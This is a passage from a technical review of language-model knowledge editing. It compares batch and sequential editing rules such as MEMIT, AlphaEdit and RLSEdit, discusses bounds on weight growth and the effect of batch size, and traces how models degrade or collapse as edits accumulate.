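The result is a little surprising, because Fang and colleagues derived their third term by assuming that the edited matrix already returns the right values for earlier keys, which is usually false. In the example, the first key returns 0.5 after its edit instead of 1. The assumption is not needed because W_{t−1} minimises the earlier objective. At a minimum, the gradient from the unmet targets exactly cancels the gradient from the term that keeps the weights near their original values. Only the increase in the objective from moving away from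 that minimum remains, and the penalty on earlier keys is part of that increase.

*Towards Lifelong Model Editing via Simulating Ideal Editor* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attempt to simulate a batch. The method, SimIE, corrects an ordinary editor's weight changes so that their sum approximates the smallest change that would satisfy all the edits. The derivation needs two assumptions. If one fails, the solution stays close to optimal or stable, but if both fail, Guo and colleagues found a trade-off between optimality and stability. Liu and colleagues point out that SimIE uses the identity matrix where MEMIT has C₀, so it doesn't specifically protect pretrained knowledge.

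### Original or current weights?

Liu and colleagues place AlphaEdit in a different category from the batch-equivalent rule, which seems to contradict the proof by Wang, Zhang and colleagues. The disagreement comes down to the residual. In the notation above, the three rules of Liu and colleagues are as follows:

| Rule | Residual | Matrix inverted |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | r_t | λC₀ + k_tk_tᵀ |
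| History-regularised | r_t | S_t |
| Batch-equivalent | r_t − D_{t−1}k_t | S_t |

Their r_t is the residual on the original weights. An appendix to their paper combines the rules into one formula with an adjustable coefficient on D_{t−1}k_t, where zero gives the history-regularised rule and one gives the batch-equivalent rule. The rules therefore differ only in the correction −D_{t−1}k_t. The history-regularised rule omits it, so its update doesn't account for how earlier edits have changed the output for the new key. An editor that measures its residual on the current weights, as ordinary recursive least squares does, includes the correction automatically.

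The choice has a large effect in the two-edit example. The last column gives the outputs for the two keys when their targets are 1 and −1:

| Keys in the inverted matrix | Residual measured on | Weights, both targets 1 | Squared drift, both targets 1 | Outputs, targets 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New key only | Original weights | (0.90, 0.30) | 0.90 | 0.10, −0.10 |
| New key only | Current weights | (0.74, 0.18) | 0.58 | −0.06, −0.30 |
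| Both keys | Original weights | (0.738, 0.357) | 0.672 | 0.262, −0.005 |
| Both keys | Current weights | (0.643, 0.214) | 0.459 | 0.167, −0.167 |

When two edits agree, original-weight residuals make them overshoot, because each edit adds a correction that the other has partly made. With these residuals, the order of the edits doesn't affect the result, because each edit contributes a fixed change and the total is their sum. When the edits disagree, the history-regularised rule protects the first so well that the second has little effect.

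AlphaEdit's published formula uses V − WK, where W is the matrix before the current update. Under that definition, AlphaEdit belongs in the last row, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues are right to call it equivalent to a batch edit. The history-regularised rule that Liu and colleagues analyse belongs in the third row.

It is less clear which version Liu and colleagues used for their history-regularised baselines. They define the residual once, on the original weights, and use the same symbol in all three rules. But they explain the explosive growth of some baselines near collapse by saying that the lengths of keys and residuals can increase with the edited weights, which could happen only if the baselines took them from the edited model. If so, the missing correction doesn't explain why the baselines differed from the batch-equivalent editor. More likely, they differed because keys and target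 values changed as editing went on.

### Bounds on the growth of the weights

The main theoretical result of Liu and colleagues limits how large the edited matrix can become. They measure its size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The theorem has two assumptions. First, no key is longer than some constant C_k and no residual is longer than C_r. Second, the keys are spread over every direction, so that the average of kkᵀ is at least α in each one, for some positive α. If m is the smallest eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ, the norm after t edits is at most

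$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{History-agnostic:}\quad & \|W_0\| + \frac{C_r}{2\sqrt{m}}\,t\\
\text{History-regularised:}\quad & \|W_0\| + \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1+\log t)\\
\text{Batch-equivalent:}\quad & \|W_0\| + \frac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first bound grows linearly because each history-agnostic step can be as large as the one before. When the matrix includes the earlier keys, S_t grows in proportion to t, so step t is at most a constant divided by t, and the bound on the sum of the steps grows logarithmically. In the batch-equivalent rule, the sum of the products r_ik_iᵀ grows at most in proportion to t, so dividing it by S_t, which grows at the same rate, gives a constant bound.

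The theorem also covers methods that trim an update after computing it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero. Trimming can make each step smaller, but it doesn't change the bound on growth.

These are upper bounds, so an actual sequence may grow much less. Liu and colleagues show that their bounds can be reached, using an example where a single weight receives the same edit repeatedly. If the key, λC₀ and the original residual are all 1, the history-agnostic rule adds 1/2 every time. The history-regularised rule adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, and the total grows without limit. The batch-equivalent weight after t edits is t/(t + 1), which stays below 1.

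But the weight grows linearly in this example because the residual never shrinks, so the editor keeps making the same correction after it has already worked. A history-agnostic editor that measured its residual on the current weights would move the weight to 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, and converge to the target. Weights might still grow steadily under such an editor if the edits conflict or the targets move, but this example doesn't show that.

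The assumption about spread is also stronger than it looks, because the proofs of the logarithmic and constant bounds require the edit keys to cover every direction. Since t keys can cover at most t directions and a key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 dimensions, the 10,000 edits in the paper's experiments can't satisfy the condition in that model. Liu and colleagues state the condition in their appendix as something that holds in the long run. Until the keys cover every direction, even a batch-equivalent matrix can keep growing as edits arrive in new directions. In the paper's tests on Qwen3-8B with CounterFact, the norm of one edited layer rose slowly, from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000, and had not yet levelled off.

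### Where the equivalence breaks

The algebra treats each edit's key and target value as fixed. With one edited layer, the keys are fixed because they depend only on the parts of the model before the edited matrix. But earlier edits can change the target values if the editor searches for them on the edited model. Liu and colleagues avoid this by computing every key and residual from a saved copy of the original weights.

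Editing several layers causes a further problem. A change in layer 4 alters the keys that reach layer 5, so the keys already added to layer 5's S_t go out of date. For their main experiments, Liu and colleagues gave each layer its own independent objective, computed on the original model, which keeps the equivalence exact. They also tested the usual MEMIT procedure, in which each layer depends on the one before, by writing 10,000 edits into Qwen3-8B. They compared a joint batch with two sequential versions, one that searched for target values on the original model and one that searched on the current model. Edit success, in percent, was:

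| Procedure | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Joint batch | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| Sequential, targets from original model | 89.7 | 88.8 |
| Sequential, targets from current model | 93.8 | 98.3 |

Outdated keys lowered the first sequential version's score by about 2.5 points. The second version departs further from the assumptions of the proof, but it had higher edit success than the batch, perhaps because each new search could compensate for the effects of earlier edits. On CounterFact, however, its paraphrase score was two points lower than the batch's. The batch is optimal only for its own objective, which fits vectors inside a layer and doesn't directly measure the model's answers.

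#### Rounding error

Computers store weights with limited precision, and a recursive calculation carries its rounding errors into every later step. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of computing the same batch-equivalent rule in standard 32-bit arithmetic, again on Qwen3-8B. These are the edit success rates on CounterFact, in percent:

| Calculation | 2,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
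| Joint batch | 97.6 | 91.3 |
| Update both the inverse and the weights recursively | 95.3 | 81.2 |
| Recompute the inverse, update the weights recursively | 96.9 | 88.2 |
| Keep running sums, recompute the change from W₀ | 97.6 | 91.3 |

After 10,000 edits, the fully recursive version had lost ten points to rounding alone. The last version avoids this problem by adding each new edit to the two sums in the batch formula, S_t and the sum of r_ik_iᵀ, and then solving for the whole change again rather than building on an earlier solution.

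The fully recursive version wrote 10,000 edits into Llama-3-8B in about 9 hours, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit. The version that matched the batch loses most of that speed advantage because it has to solve a system of 14,336 equations for each layer at every step. An operator could use the recursive version for most edits and occasionally recompute the weights from the running sums to clear the accumulated error.

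#### Stored history

The running sums remove one objection to repeating the batch whenever a request arrives, that the stored keys and values grow with every edit. The two sums contain all the information about past edits that the solver uses, and their size is fixed. For one layer of Llama-3-8B, S_t takes about 0.8 GB, and the other sum and the copy of the original weights take about 0.2 GB each.

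The sums alone don't let an operator retract an edit. If a fact changes twice, and the second request has the same key as the first but a different target, a batch-equivalent editor fits the average of the two targets, as a batch would, while a history-agnostic editor favours the newer one. For a single weight with key 1, λC₀ = 1 and targets of 1 and then −1, the history-agnostic rule ends at −0.25 and the batch-equivalent rule at 0. To retire the old request, the operator has to subtract its contribution from both sums, which requires its original key and residual. Wang, Zhang and colleagues extend their framework to contradictory edits because simple sequential rules often fail on them.

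### Soft recursive least squares

ROME forces each new edit to fit exactly, while AlphaEdit nearly forbids changes along the directions that ordinary keys use. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, replaced both constraints with penalties. Their editor, RLSEdit, looks for the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\|WK_i - V_i\|^2 + \rho^2\|W-W_0\|^2 + \mu^2\|WK_0-V_0\|^2$$

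(The paper writes λ for ρ.) The first term covers every edit so far, and the last is MEMIT's preservation term. The middle term is new. It penalises any movement away from the original weights, including movement in directions that the sample of ordinary keys misses. Making μ very large recovers hard preservation, and giving selected edits unlimited weight forces them to fit exactly.

RLSEdit solves this objective with the recursion derived above, using the Woodbury identity and the residual on the current weights. The time per update depends on the size of the new batch, not on how many edits came before. In tests with 10,000 edits, its updates ran 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast as AlphaEdit's.

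The penalties also limit drift without any assumption about the spread of the keys. The objective is no higher at the chosen matrix than at W₀, so ρ²‖W − W₀‖² is at most the sum of the squared original residuals. If the residuals have bounded length, the drift grows no faster than the square root of t. This is weaker than the constant bound of Liu and colleagues, but it holds from the first edit.

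Bounding the size of the weights doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its knowledge. Wang, Lyu and colleagues proved that, if the statistics of the incoming edits stabilize and the penalties stay fixed, the weights converge to a matrix that fits the edits alone. The influence of the preservation terms shrinks toward zero as edits accumulate. To maintain it, the operator must increase ρ² or μ² in proportion to the number of edits. The same applies to any batch-equivalent version of MEMIT with a fixed λ.

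The two penalties were not equally useful. The best setting for Qwen2.5-7B had ρ = 0, which removes the new term and leaves MEMIT's joint objective, solved recursively. On Llama-3-8B, the chosen setting of ρ = 3 and μ = 20,000 gave RLSEdit an edit success of 89.9 percent after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The reported figure with ρ = 0 was 87.0 percent, but that run used μ = 12,000, which may account for some of the difference. AlphaEdit reached 66.8 percent on Llama-3-8B in the same tests. On Qwen2.5-7B the two methods were nearly level, at 94.5 percent for RLSEdit and 94.1 percent for AlphaEdit.

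RLSEdit retained early edits less well than late ones, whereas an editor exactly equivalent to batch editing would retain both equally well, apart from chance differences between the facts. After all 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 71.2 percent on the first 500 and 81.3 percent on the first 4,000, compared with 89.9 percent overall. Outdated keys are a likely cause because the edits changed five consecutive layers. Rounding error in the recursive updates could have added to the loss.

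## Few large batches or many small ones

An operator can write 1,000 edits in one update, in ten updates of 100, or one at a time. Since 2024, several groups have compared these schedules by keeping the total number of edits (N) fixed and varying the batch size (B). Their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, a medium-sized batch worked best. In others, MEMIT did best with the largest batch tested, while a fine-tuning editor did best with single edits.

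None of these experiments can separate damage caused by small batches from damage caused by many rounds, because when N = B × T is fixed, halving the batch size (B) doubles the number of rounds (T).

### An apparent optimum at 1,024

Yoon and colleagues wrote 4,096 CounterFact edits into Llama-3-8B with MEMIT and with EMMET, using batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. The single batch of 4,096 did worst on edit success, paraphrase success and the combined score, which is the harmonic mean of those two and the neighbourhood score. The researchers concluded that 1,024 was the best batch size for both editors, and that work on scaling up should combine batches with sequential editing. But the neighbourhood score alone was better with larger batches, so the best size depends on how much an operator cares about preserving nearby facts.

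The experiment edited only layer 1, so the whole change was made to one matrix, while MEMIT normally spreads it over several. It also included no general benchmark, so a schedule could have scored well even if it ruined the model's arithmetic or reading comprehension.

The tuning of MEMIT's λ at a batch size of 1,024 is a more serious problem, because it gave that size an advantage. Using the same λ at every size doesn't give the same protection at every size. Suppose that four edits all ask a single weight with key 1 to return 1, the weight starts at 0, and λC₀ = 1. The results, with residuals measured on the current weights, are:

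- one batch of four moves the weight to 0.8
- two batches of two move it to 0.889
- four single edits move it to 0.938

MEMIT penalises each round's change from the current weights, not from the original ones, so it does not penalise drift from earlier rounds. An operator would have to double λ to end at 0.8 with single edits.

In this example, smaller batches fit the edits more closely and move the weights further. Something similar happened in Llama-3-8B, where four batches of 1,024 had higher edit success than one batch of 4,096 but disturbed neighbouring facts more. Real edits rarely share a key, so the effect should be weaker in practice. The tuning runs showed that the scores are very sensitive to λ, so using a separate λ for each batch size might have changed which one scored best.

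This can't explain the EMMET results, because Yoon and colleagues ran EMMET with its constant at zero, which makes every batch fit its targets exactly. The exact fit may explain those results instead, since a larger batch contains more pairs of nearly identical keys.

There is also some doubt about the smallest batch size. Yoon and colleagues describe a batch size of 1 as sequential ROME. This is correct for EMMET, but MEMIT with a large λ fits a single edit much more loosely than ROME does. If their MEMIT curve uses ROME for batch size 1, the editor changes along with the batch size.

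### MEMIT in ever smaller batches

In the *Mirage* experiments, MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch, and its score fell sharply as the batches got smaller. Yang and colleagues built a dataset, QAEdit, from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited Llama-3-8B on up to 1,000 questions that it had answered incorrectly. The edited model wrote out its answers, and another language model judged whether they were right.

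A single large batch was the best schedule for making 1,000 edits, but it still worked badly. No combination of editor and batch size reached 30 percent after 1,000 edits, whereas MEMIT had scored 64.9 percent on a larger set of QAEdit questions with one edit per model.

In a smaller test, Yang and colleagues split 100 questions into five batches of 20, applied them in turn with MEMIT, and retested every earlier batch after each round. The first batch scored high at first, but its score dropped steeply as later batches overwrote its edits. MEMIT also became worse at writing new edits within the five rounds.

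Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, wrote 2,000 CounterFact edits into Llama-3-8B in batches of 200, 100, 50 and 10, which took 10, 20, 40 and 200 rounds. MEMIT performed worse as the batches shrank, with an especially large drop at 10.

MEMIT was already performing poorly on Llama-3-8B before that drop. In the main comparison, with batches of 100, its edit success was 65.7 percent and its neighbourhood score was 51.6 percent. Choosing at random between the old and new answers would score about 50 percent on both. On GPT-J, the same schedule gave 98.6 and 63.6 percent, so the batch size at which MEMIT breaks down evidently depends heavily on the model.

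Lin, Beigi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Dual Facets*, measured general ability, which Yoon and colleagues had left out. They edited Llama-2-7B with MEMIT in batches of 1 to 1,000 and tested it on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. For the same total number of edits, larger batches reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. When edits were made one at a time, accuracy fell from 49.6 percent to 0.5 percent after 100 edits. Guessing would score 20 percent, so the model had almost stopped giving valid answers.

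In the largest and most recent test, from November 2026, Liu and colleagues found that batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits, while sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000. The sequential runs applied one edit at a time to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The large batch had a cost too. On Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues recorded these scores for joint batches of CounterFact edits, in percent:

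| Edits in the batch | Edit success | Paraphrase success | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 97.6 | 53.1 | 10.8 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 |

The low locality scores are weak evidence of damage, because this version of the test requires the original answer to be the model's top choice, which is rare even for an undamaged model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored only 21.6 percent with GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged. General ability held up well on Qwen3-8B. With the batch-equivalent editor, whose editing scores match those of the joint batch, MMLU accuracy was 72.5 percent after 1,000 edits and 70.5 percent after 10,000.

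### Fine-tuning in batches

The QAEdit experiment also tested FT-M, a fine-tuning editor, for which batch size had the opposite effect. FT-M did best with single edits and much worse with larger batches, up to 80, the most that fit in the GPU's memory. Yang and colleagues used the same model and questions for both editors, so neither the data nor the scoring can explain the difference.

One suggested explanation for why batch size affects FT-M and MEMIT differently is that they combine edits in different ways. FT-M minimises one loss for the whole batch, and training can lower this loss while leaving some edits poorly learned. MEMIT finds each edit's target value separately, so a difficult edit doesn't interfere with finding the target value for an easy one. This plausibly explains why large batches hurt FT-M more than MEMIT, but not why small batches hurt MEMIT.

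FT-M's best result was also poor. With 1,000 single edits, the model answered 22.9 percent of the edited questions correctly and kept only 0.4 percent of its answers to unrelated questions. An operator who checked only the edited questions would choose this schedule and miss the loss of nearly all the unrelated answers. The finding also applies only to training on each batch in turn, not to breadth-first training.

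Yang and colleagues tried the hypernetwork editor MEND as well, in batches of up to 16. It scored zero at every size.

### Batches of ten with more edits

A comparison by Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) seems to support small batches, but it changes the total number of edits along with the batch size. Their paper, *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, introduced MOSE, which multiplies the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding a change to it. They tested MOSE and six older editors with single edits and with batches of 10, and concluded that the older methods did more damage when writing several facts at each step than when writing one.

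The single-edit test ran for 4,000 steps, which makes 4,000 edits. The other test ran for 500 steps of 10, which makes 5,000. The batched runs therefore had a quarter more edits and one-eighth as many rounds. Edit success on CounterFact, in percent, was:

| Model and editor | 4,000 × 1 | 500 × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, EMMET | 64.0 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 90.2 | 82.2 |
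| Llama-3-8B, MOSE | 98.9 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 95.2 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MOSE | 99.8 | 97.8 |

The column headings give rounds × edits per round. Most of these differences are small, and the extra 1,000 edits could account for them, so the table can't show that batches of 10 are worse than single edits. It is evidence against the idea that damage depends only on the number of rounds, because 500 rounds should then have done much less harm than 4,000.

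### How far the results really conflict

Lin and colleagues compared batch sizes with the total number of edits held fixed, and did so for a range of totals.

| Experiment | Model | Editor | N | B | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | MEMIT, EMMET | 4,096 | 1 to 4,096 | Edit success, paraphrases | 1,024 best, 4,096 worst |
| Yoon and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | MEMIT, EMMET | 4,096 | 1 to 4,096 | Neighbourhood score | Larger is better |
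| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 1,000 | Up to 1,000 | Written answers | 1,000 best |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | FT-M | 1,000 | 1 to 80 | Written answers | 1 best |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 2,000 | 10 to 200 | Five editing scores | Smaller is worse |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | Several | 1 to 1,000 | CommonsenseQA | Larger is better |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MEMIT, AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 1 or 10,000 | Edit success, sentiment | 10,000 better |

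For MEMIT, the evidence consistently favours larger batches up to about 1,000 edits. If 1,024 was the best size for Yoon and colleagues, then smaller batches did no better, and none of the other tests with intermediate sizes went above 1,000. The results therefore agree more than they first appear to.

The findings conflict on larger batches. Yoon and colleagues found that one batch of 4,096 edits had lower edit success than several smaller batches. Liu and colleagues found that a batch of 10,000 worked far better than single edits, but they tested no sizes in between, so four batches of 2,500 might have done better still. They also spread the edits over five layers, whereas Yoon and colleagues used one, and a single layer could plausibly start to fail at a smaller batch size.

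#### Remembering earlier edits

Small batches probably hurt MEMIT because its usual formula is history-agnostic, so each extra round puts all the earlier edits at risk again.

Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the batch size at 1 and gradually adding the keys of earlier edits to the matrix that MEMIT inverts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed stable for longer as the weight on those keys rose from 0 to 0.5. The batch size and the number of rounds didn't change, so they can't explain the improvement. With fixed keys and targets, the batch-equivalent rule gives the same weights whatever the batch size. The harm from small batches therefore comes from failing to account for earlier edits, not from the batch size itself.

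The results for Neuron-level Sequential Editing (NSE), the editor that Jiang and colleagues proposed, fit this explanation. NSE performed well at all four batch sizes, including 10, where MEMIT did worst. After each round, NSE adds that round's keys to the keys it is designed to preserve. But it differs from MEMIT in three other ways: it computes target values from the original weights, changes only the neurons most active for the current edits, and repeats the update for edits that miss their targets.

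Jiang and colleagues removed these three features one at a time, using batches of 100 on Llama-3-8B. Computing targets from the current weights lowered the neighbourhood score from 87.7 to 76.6 percent but raised paraphrase success from 78.4 to 91.2 percent. Removing either of the other two features changed the neighbourhood score by less than 0.1 points. MEMIT scored 51.6 percent, so NSE kept most of its advantage in every case. The most likely source of this remaining advantage is the memory of earlier keys, which they didn't remove. This is an inference by elimination, and a direct test would be better because the features could compensate for each other.

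#### The choice of measure

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Yoon and colleagues would have chosen a larger batch if they had looked only at neighbouring facts. FT-M's best schedule performs reasonably on edited questions but terribly on unrelated ones.

Measures that compare only two answers can also fail to distinguish a weak edit from a ruined model. MEMIT's edit success was still 65.7 percent after 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, even though its scores in Jiang and colleagues' tests of general ability, with the same batch size, had fallen to zero after roughly 1,000 to 2,000 edits. The tests that required written answers or measured general ability are therefore better evidence of damage, and in those tests MEMIT did better with larger batches.

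#### Which comparisons isolate batch size

The MEMIT comparisons by Yang, Jiang, Lin and their colleagues come closest to isolating batch size, because each keeps the model, editor and total number of edits the same. An operator can use them to decide how to divide a set of edits when using unmodified MEMIT. They can't show that batch size is the underlying cause, because smaller batches also mean more rounds, and MEMIT forgets more when there are more rounds.

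The batch and sequential runs by Liu and colleagues address the same question for the two extremes. The experiment by Yoon and colleagues also addresses it, but its results are harder to interpret because of the tuning at 1,024 and because the editor may have changed at a batch size of 1. Comparing MEMIT with FT-M or NSE shows differences between editors rather than the effect of batch size, and the MOSE tests vary both the total number of edits and the number of rounds.

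Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. With a batch size of 1, AlphaEdit scored 90.2 percent after 4,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in tests by Xu and colleagues, but it failed after about 2,000 edits in tests by Liu and colleagues, who used the Instruct version. A gap that large could easily hide the effect of changing the batch size.

The number of rounds doesn't give a simple rule either. MEMIT did serious damage within about 20 rounds in two experiments, even though one made single edits to Llama-2-7B and the other edited Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. But the history-agnostic editors that Liu and colleagues tested typically lasted for a few hundred rounds of single edits, so any limit on the number of rounds must depend on the model and the details of the editor.

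Repeating the MEMIT comparisons with λ tuned separately for each batch size would help. In the four-edit example, making the edits one at a time took twice the λ to keep drift as low as one batch did, so a larger λ might make small batches less harmful, though it would also weaken the edits. Running these tuned comparisons with batches of 1,000 to 10,000 and a general benchmark could also show whether Yoon and colleagues found a real upper limit on batch size or only the best size for the λ they chose.

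## What fails as the number of edits grows

An editor that works well for ten edits can ruin a model within a few hundred. The damage tends to reach earlier edits and closely related facts first, then unrelated facts and reasoning, and finally the ability to write readable text. Some models go through these stages slowly, while others drop from a nearly normal MMLU score to zero over a span of ten edits.

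### From earlier edits to unusable text

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, edited three models on medical exam questions that the models had answered wrongly, and retested them at intervals up to 100 sequential edits. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small low-rank matrices added to its weights, was among the better editing methods for a single edit, but its accuracy on the medical benchmark was close to zero after 50 to 100 edits. MEMIT's accuracy also fell quickly, while AlphaEdit's stayed moderate.

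Accuracy also fell on medical knowledge that had not been edited. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, accuracy on the medical subjects in MMLU had fallen by 9.5 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.3 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. The drops on non-medical subjects were only about a third as large. Qwen2.5-7B lost 28.3 percent on the medical subjects, yet its scores on four general benchmarks hardly fell, and its arithmetic score rose from 81.9 to 83.6 percent. Testing only on the general benchmarks would therefore have missed the damage to the knowledge closest to the edits.

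A model can lose facts unrelated to medicine before it loses reasoning ability. After the same 100 edits, Llama-3.2-3B's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 33.8 to 27.6 percent, while its arithmetic score fell only from 64.6 to 62.2 percent.

MEMIT did far more harm. These are Chen and colleagues' scores for two models after 0, 50 and 100 MEMIT edits, in percent:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
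|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.4, 79.5, 77.6 | 79.2, 26.2, 25.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 32.4, 27.7, 21.8 | 51.9, 0.0, 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 64.7, 63.4, 56.5 | 54.1, 47.6, 47.9 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 81.9, 65.9, 1.1 | 77.9, 0.0, 0.0 |

Qwen lost nearly all its arithmetic ability, while its common-sense score barely changed. The test formats explain part of this difference. A GSM8K answer takes several written steps, and one mistake can make it wrong, whereas HellaSwag only requires the model to give the right ending a higher probability than three others. Llama had already collapsed by the 50th edit and was producing random punctuation.

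In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example of how reasoning breaks down. They asked Llama-2-7B for a program's total downloads over three months, with 60 in the first month, three times as many in the second and 30 percent fewer in the third than in the second. The unedited model worked through the steps and correctly answered 366. After 50 ROME edits, the model repeated most of the question in good English and answered 9. After 100, it wrote the number 4 over and over. When the researchers made 10,000 sequential edits to several models with ROME, MEMIT or PMET (a close relative of MEMIT), the models returned empty strings or random characters whatever the input.

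### Gradual decline and sudden failure

Li and colleagues also measured MMLU after different numbers of single CounterFact edits. Their scores, in percent, show both kinds of failure:

| Model and editor | 0 edits | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ROME | 45.9 | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | – |
| Llama-2-7B, MEMIT | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 62.3 | 61.5 | 38.6 | 0.0 | – |
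| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, PMET | 62.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The models had to write out their answers, so they could score below the 25 percent expected from guessing, and a score of zero means they gave no usable answers.

ROME's decline was gradual between 20 and 100 edits. PMET's failure on Mistral-7B was much more abrupt. The model still scored 62.0 percent after 10 edits, although its accuracy on another test, CommonsenseQA, had already dropped from 69.5 to 37.9 percent. Similarly, after 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B's MMLU score was down by less than two points, but its GSM8K score had fallen from 14.4 to 9.9 percent. A failure can look sudden because the tester checked too rarely or used a test on which scores drop late. Later work has also looked for signs of approaching collapse in the edited weights.

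Scores don't always fall steadily. When Gu and colleagues applied single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-1, performance on their eight tasks fluctuated widely around a downward trend. One edit with KN, an older editor that changes individual neurons it links to a fact, reduced both models' scores to nearly zero on every task.

A stable score can also mean that an editor isn't changing much. In tests by Li and colleagues, MEND left Llama-2-7B's MMLU score at 45.7 percent after 1,000 edits, while GRACE, which doesn't change the original weights, reduced it to zero after 100. But in the *Mirage* experiments by Yang and colleagues, GRACE preserved unrelated answers and MEND destroyed them. Differences in implementation seem the most likely cause of this disagreement. Li and colleagues measured general ability rather than edit success, so their results can't show whether MEND's edits worked.

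Li and colleagues also concluded that larger models and instruction-tuned models resist damage better, but their data support this only weakly. In the Pythia family, MMLU accuracy after ten ROME edits was 22.7 percent for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 2.6 percent for the 12-billion-parameter model. The reported GSM8K score of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 20.3 to 15.3 percent after one ROME edit, the same score reported for the base model after one edit. The chat model's other ROME scores also nearly match the base model's, so some of these scores may come from the wrong model.

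### Single edits that break a model

A single ROME edit can wreck a model, so not every collapse comes from accumulated damage. In *Butterfly Effect*, Yang and colleagues tested single CounterFact edits on fresh copies of three models and counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse. This happened with 77 edits to GPT-2 XL, 85 to GPT-J and 21 to Llama-2-7B, a tiny share of the dataset. The worst edit to GPT-2 XL raised its perplexity from 68 to about 180,000 and cut its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 44.6 percent to zero.

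Most of the harmful edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a single common word as their subject, such as "Arthur", "Minecraft" or "Canada".

*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) and *The Fall of ROME* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) independently proposed a repair. The fault was a mismatch in ROME's original code. The formula uses the subject's key in three places: the residual, the row vector and the denominator. The code used two different keys. It built the row vector from the averaged key, here written k̄, which comes mostly from texts with other words in front of the subject. For the residual and the denominator, it used k, the key from the bare prompt. The update was therefore

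$$\Delta = (v - W_0k)\,\frac{\bar{k}^\top C_0^{-1}}{\bar{k}^\top C_0^{-1}k}$$

The denominator is always positive when both keys are the same, because C₀⁻¹ is positive definite, but it can come close to zero when they differ. If it falls from 10 to 0.01, the update becomes a thousand times as large.

The keys are usually similar enough that the mismatch does no harm. But they differ sharply when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, because a transformer's internal vectors at the first position are unlike those at later positions. The *Butterfly Effect* paper also found that ZsRE edits to GPT-J caused no single-edit collapses, which fits this explanation because ZsRE prompts are questions and so rarely begin with the subject.

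Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, reproduced the fault in GPT-2 XL using three edits that the earlier studies had not included:

- "China is located on the continent of" was changed to end in "Antarctica". The subject is one token at the start of the prompt. Perplexity rose fifty-fold, and the denominator and the size of the update were both about three orders of magnitude outside their normal range.
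- "Sri Lanka is located to the south of" was changed to end in "Australia". The subject is at the start but has more than one token, and the edit did no such damage.
- "The capital of Germany is" was changed to end in "Paris". The subject is one token but comes later in the prompt, and again the model was fine.

The repaired version of ROME uses the same key throughout, and with it all the measurements for the China edit returned to normal. This demonstrates the fault clearly, but one harmful edit isn't enough to estimate how often it occurs. The single-token pattern also doesn't fit Llama-2-7B, where the harmful subjects were mostly longer names such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." and "Joe Garagiola Sr."

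#### Why accumulated damage is a different fault

The repair doesn't prevent collapse over a long sequence. Yang and colleagues used repaired ROME in the *Mirage* experiments, and it still failed almost completely over 1,000 sequential edits. MEMIT and LoRA can also cause collapse, even though they don't divide by ROME's denominator.

Original ROME can also do little damage when the sequence excludes the edits that trigger the fault. Yang and colleagues applied 107 ordinary CounterFact edits in turn to Llama-2-7B. Perplexity rose only from 37.3 to 37.5, and accuracy on four MMLU subjects fell from 36.9 to 36.8 percent. When they instead applied 107 edits that had each broken at least one of the three models, perplexity reached about 10¹¹.

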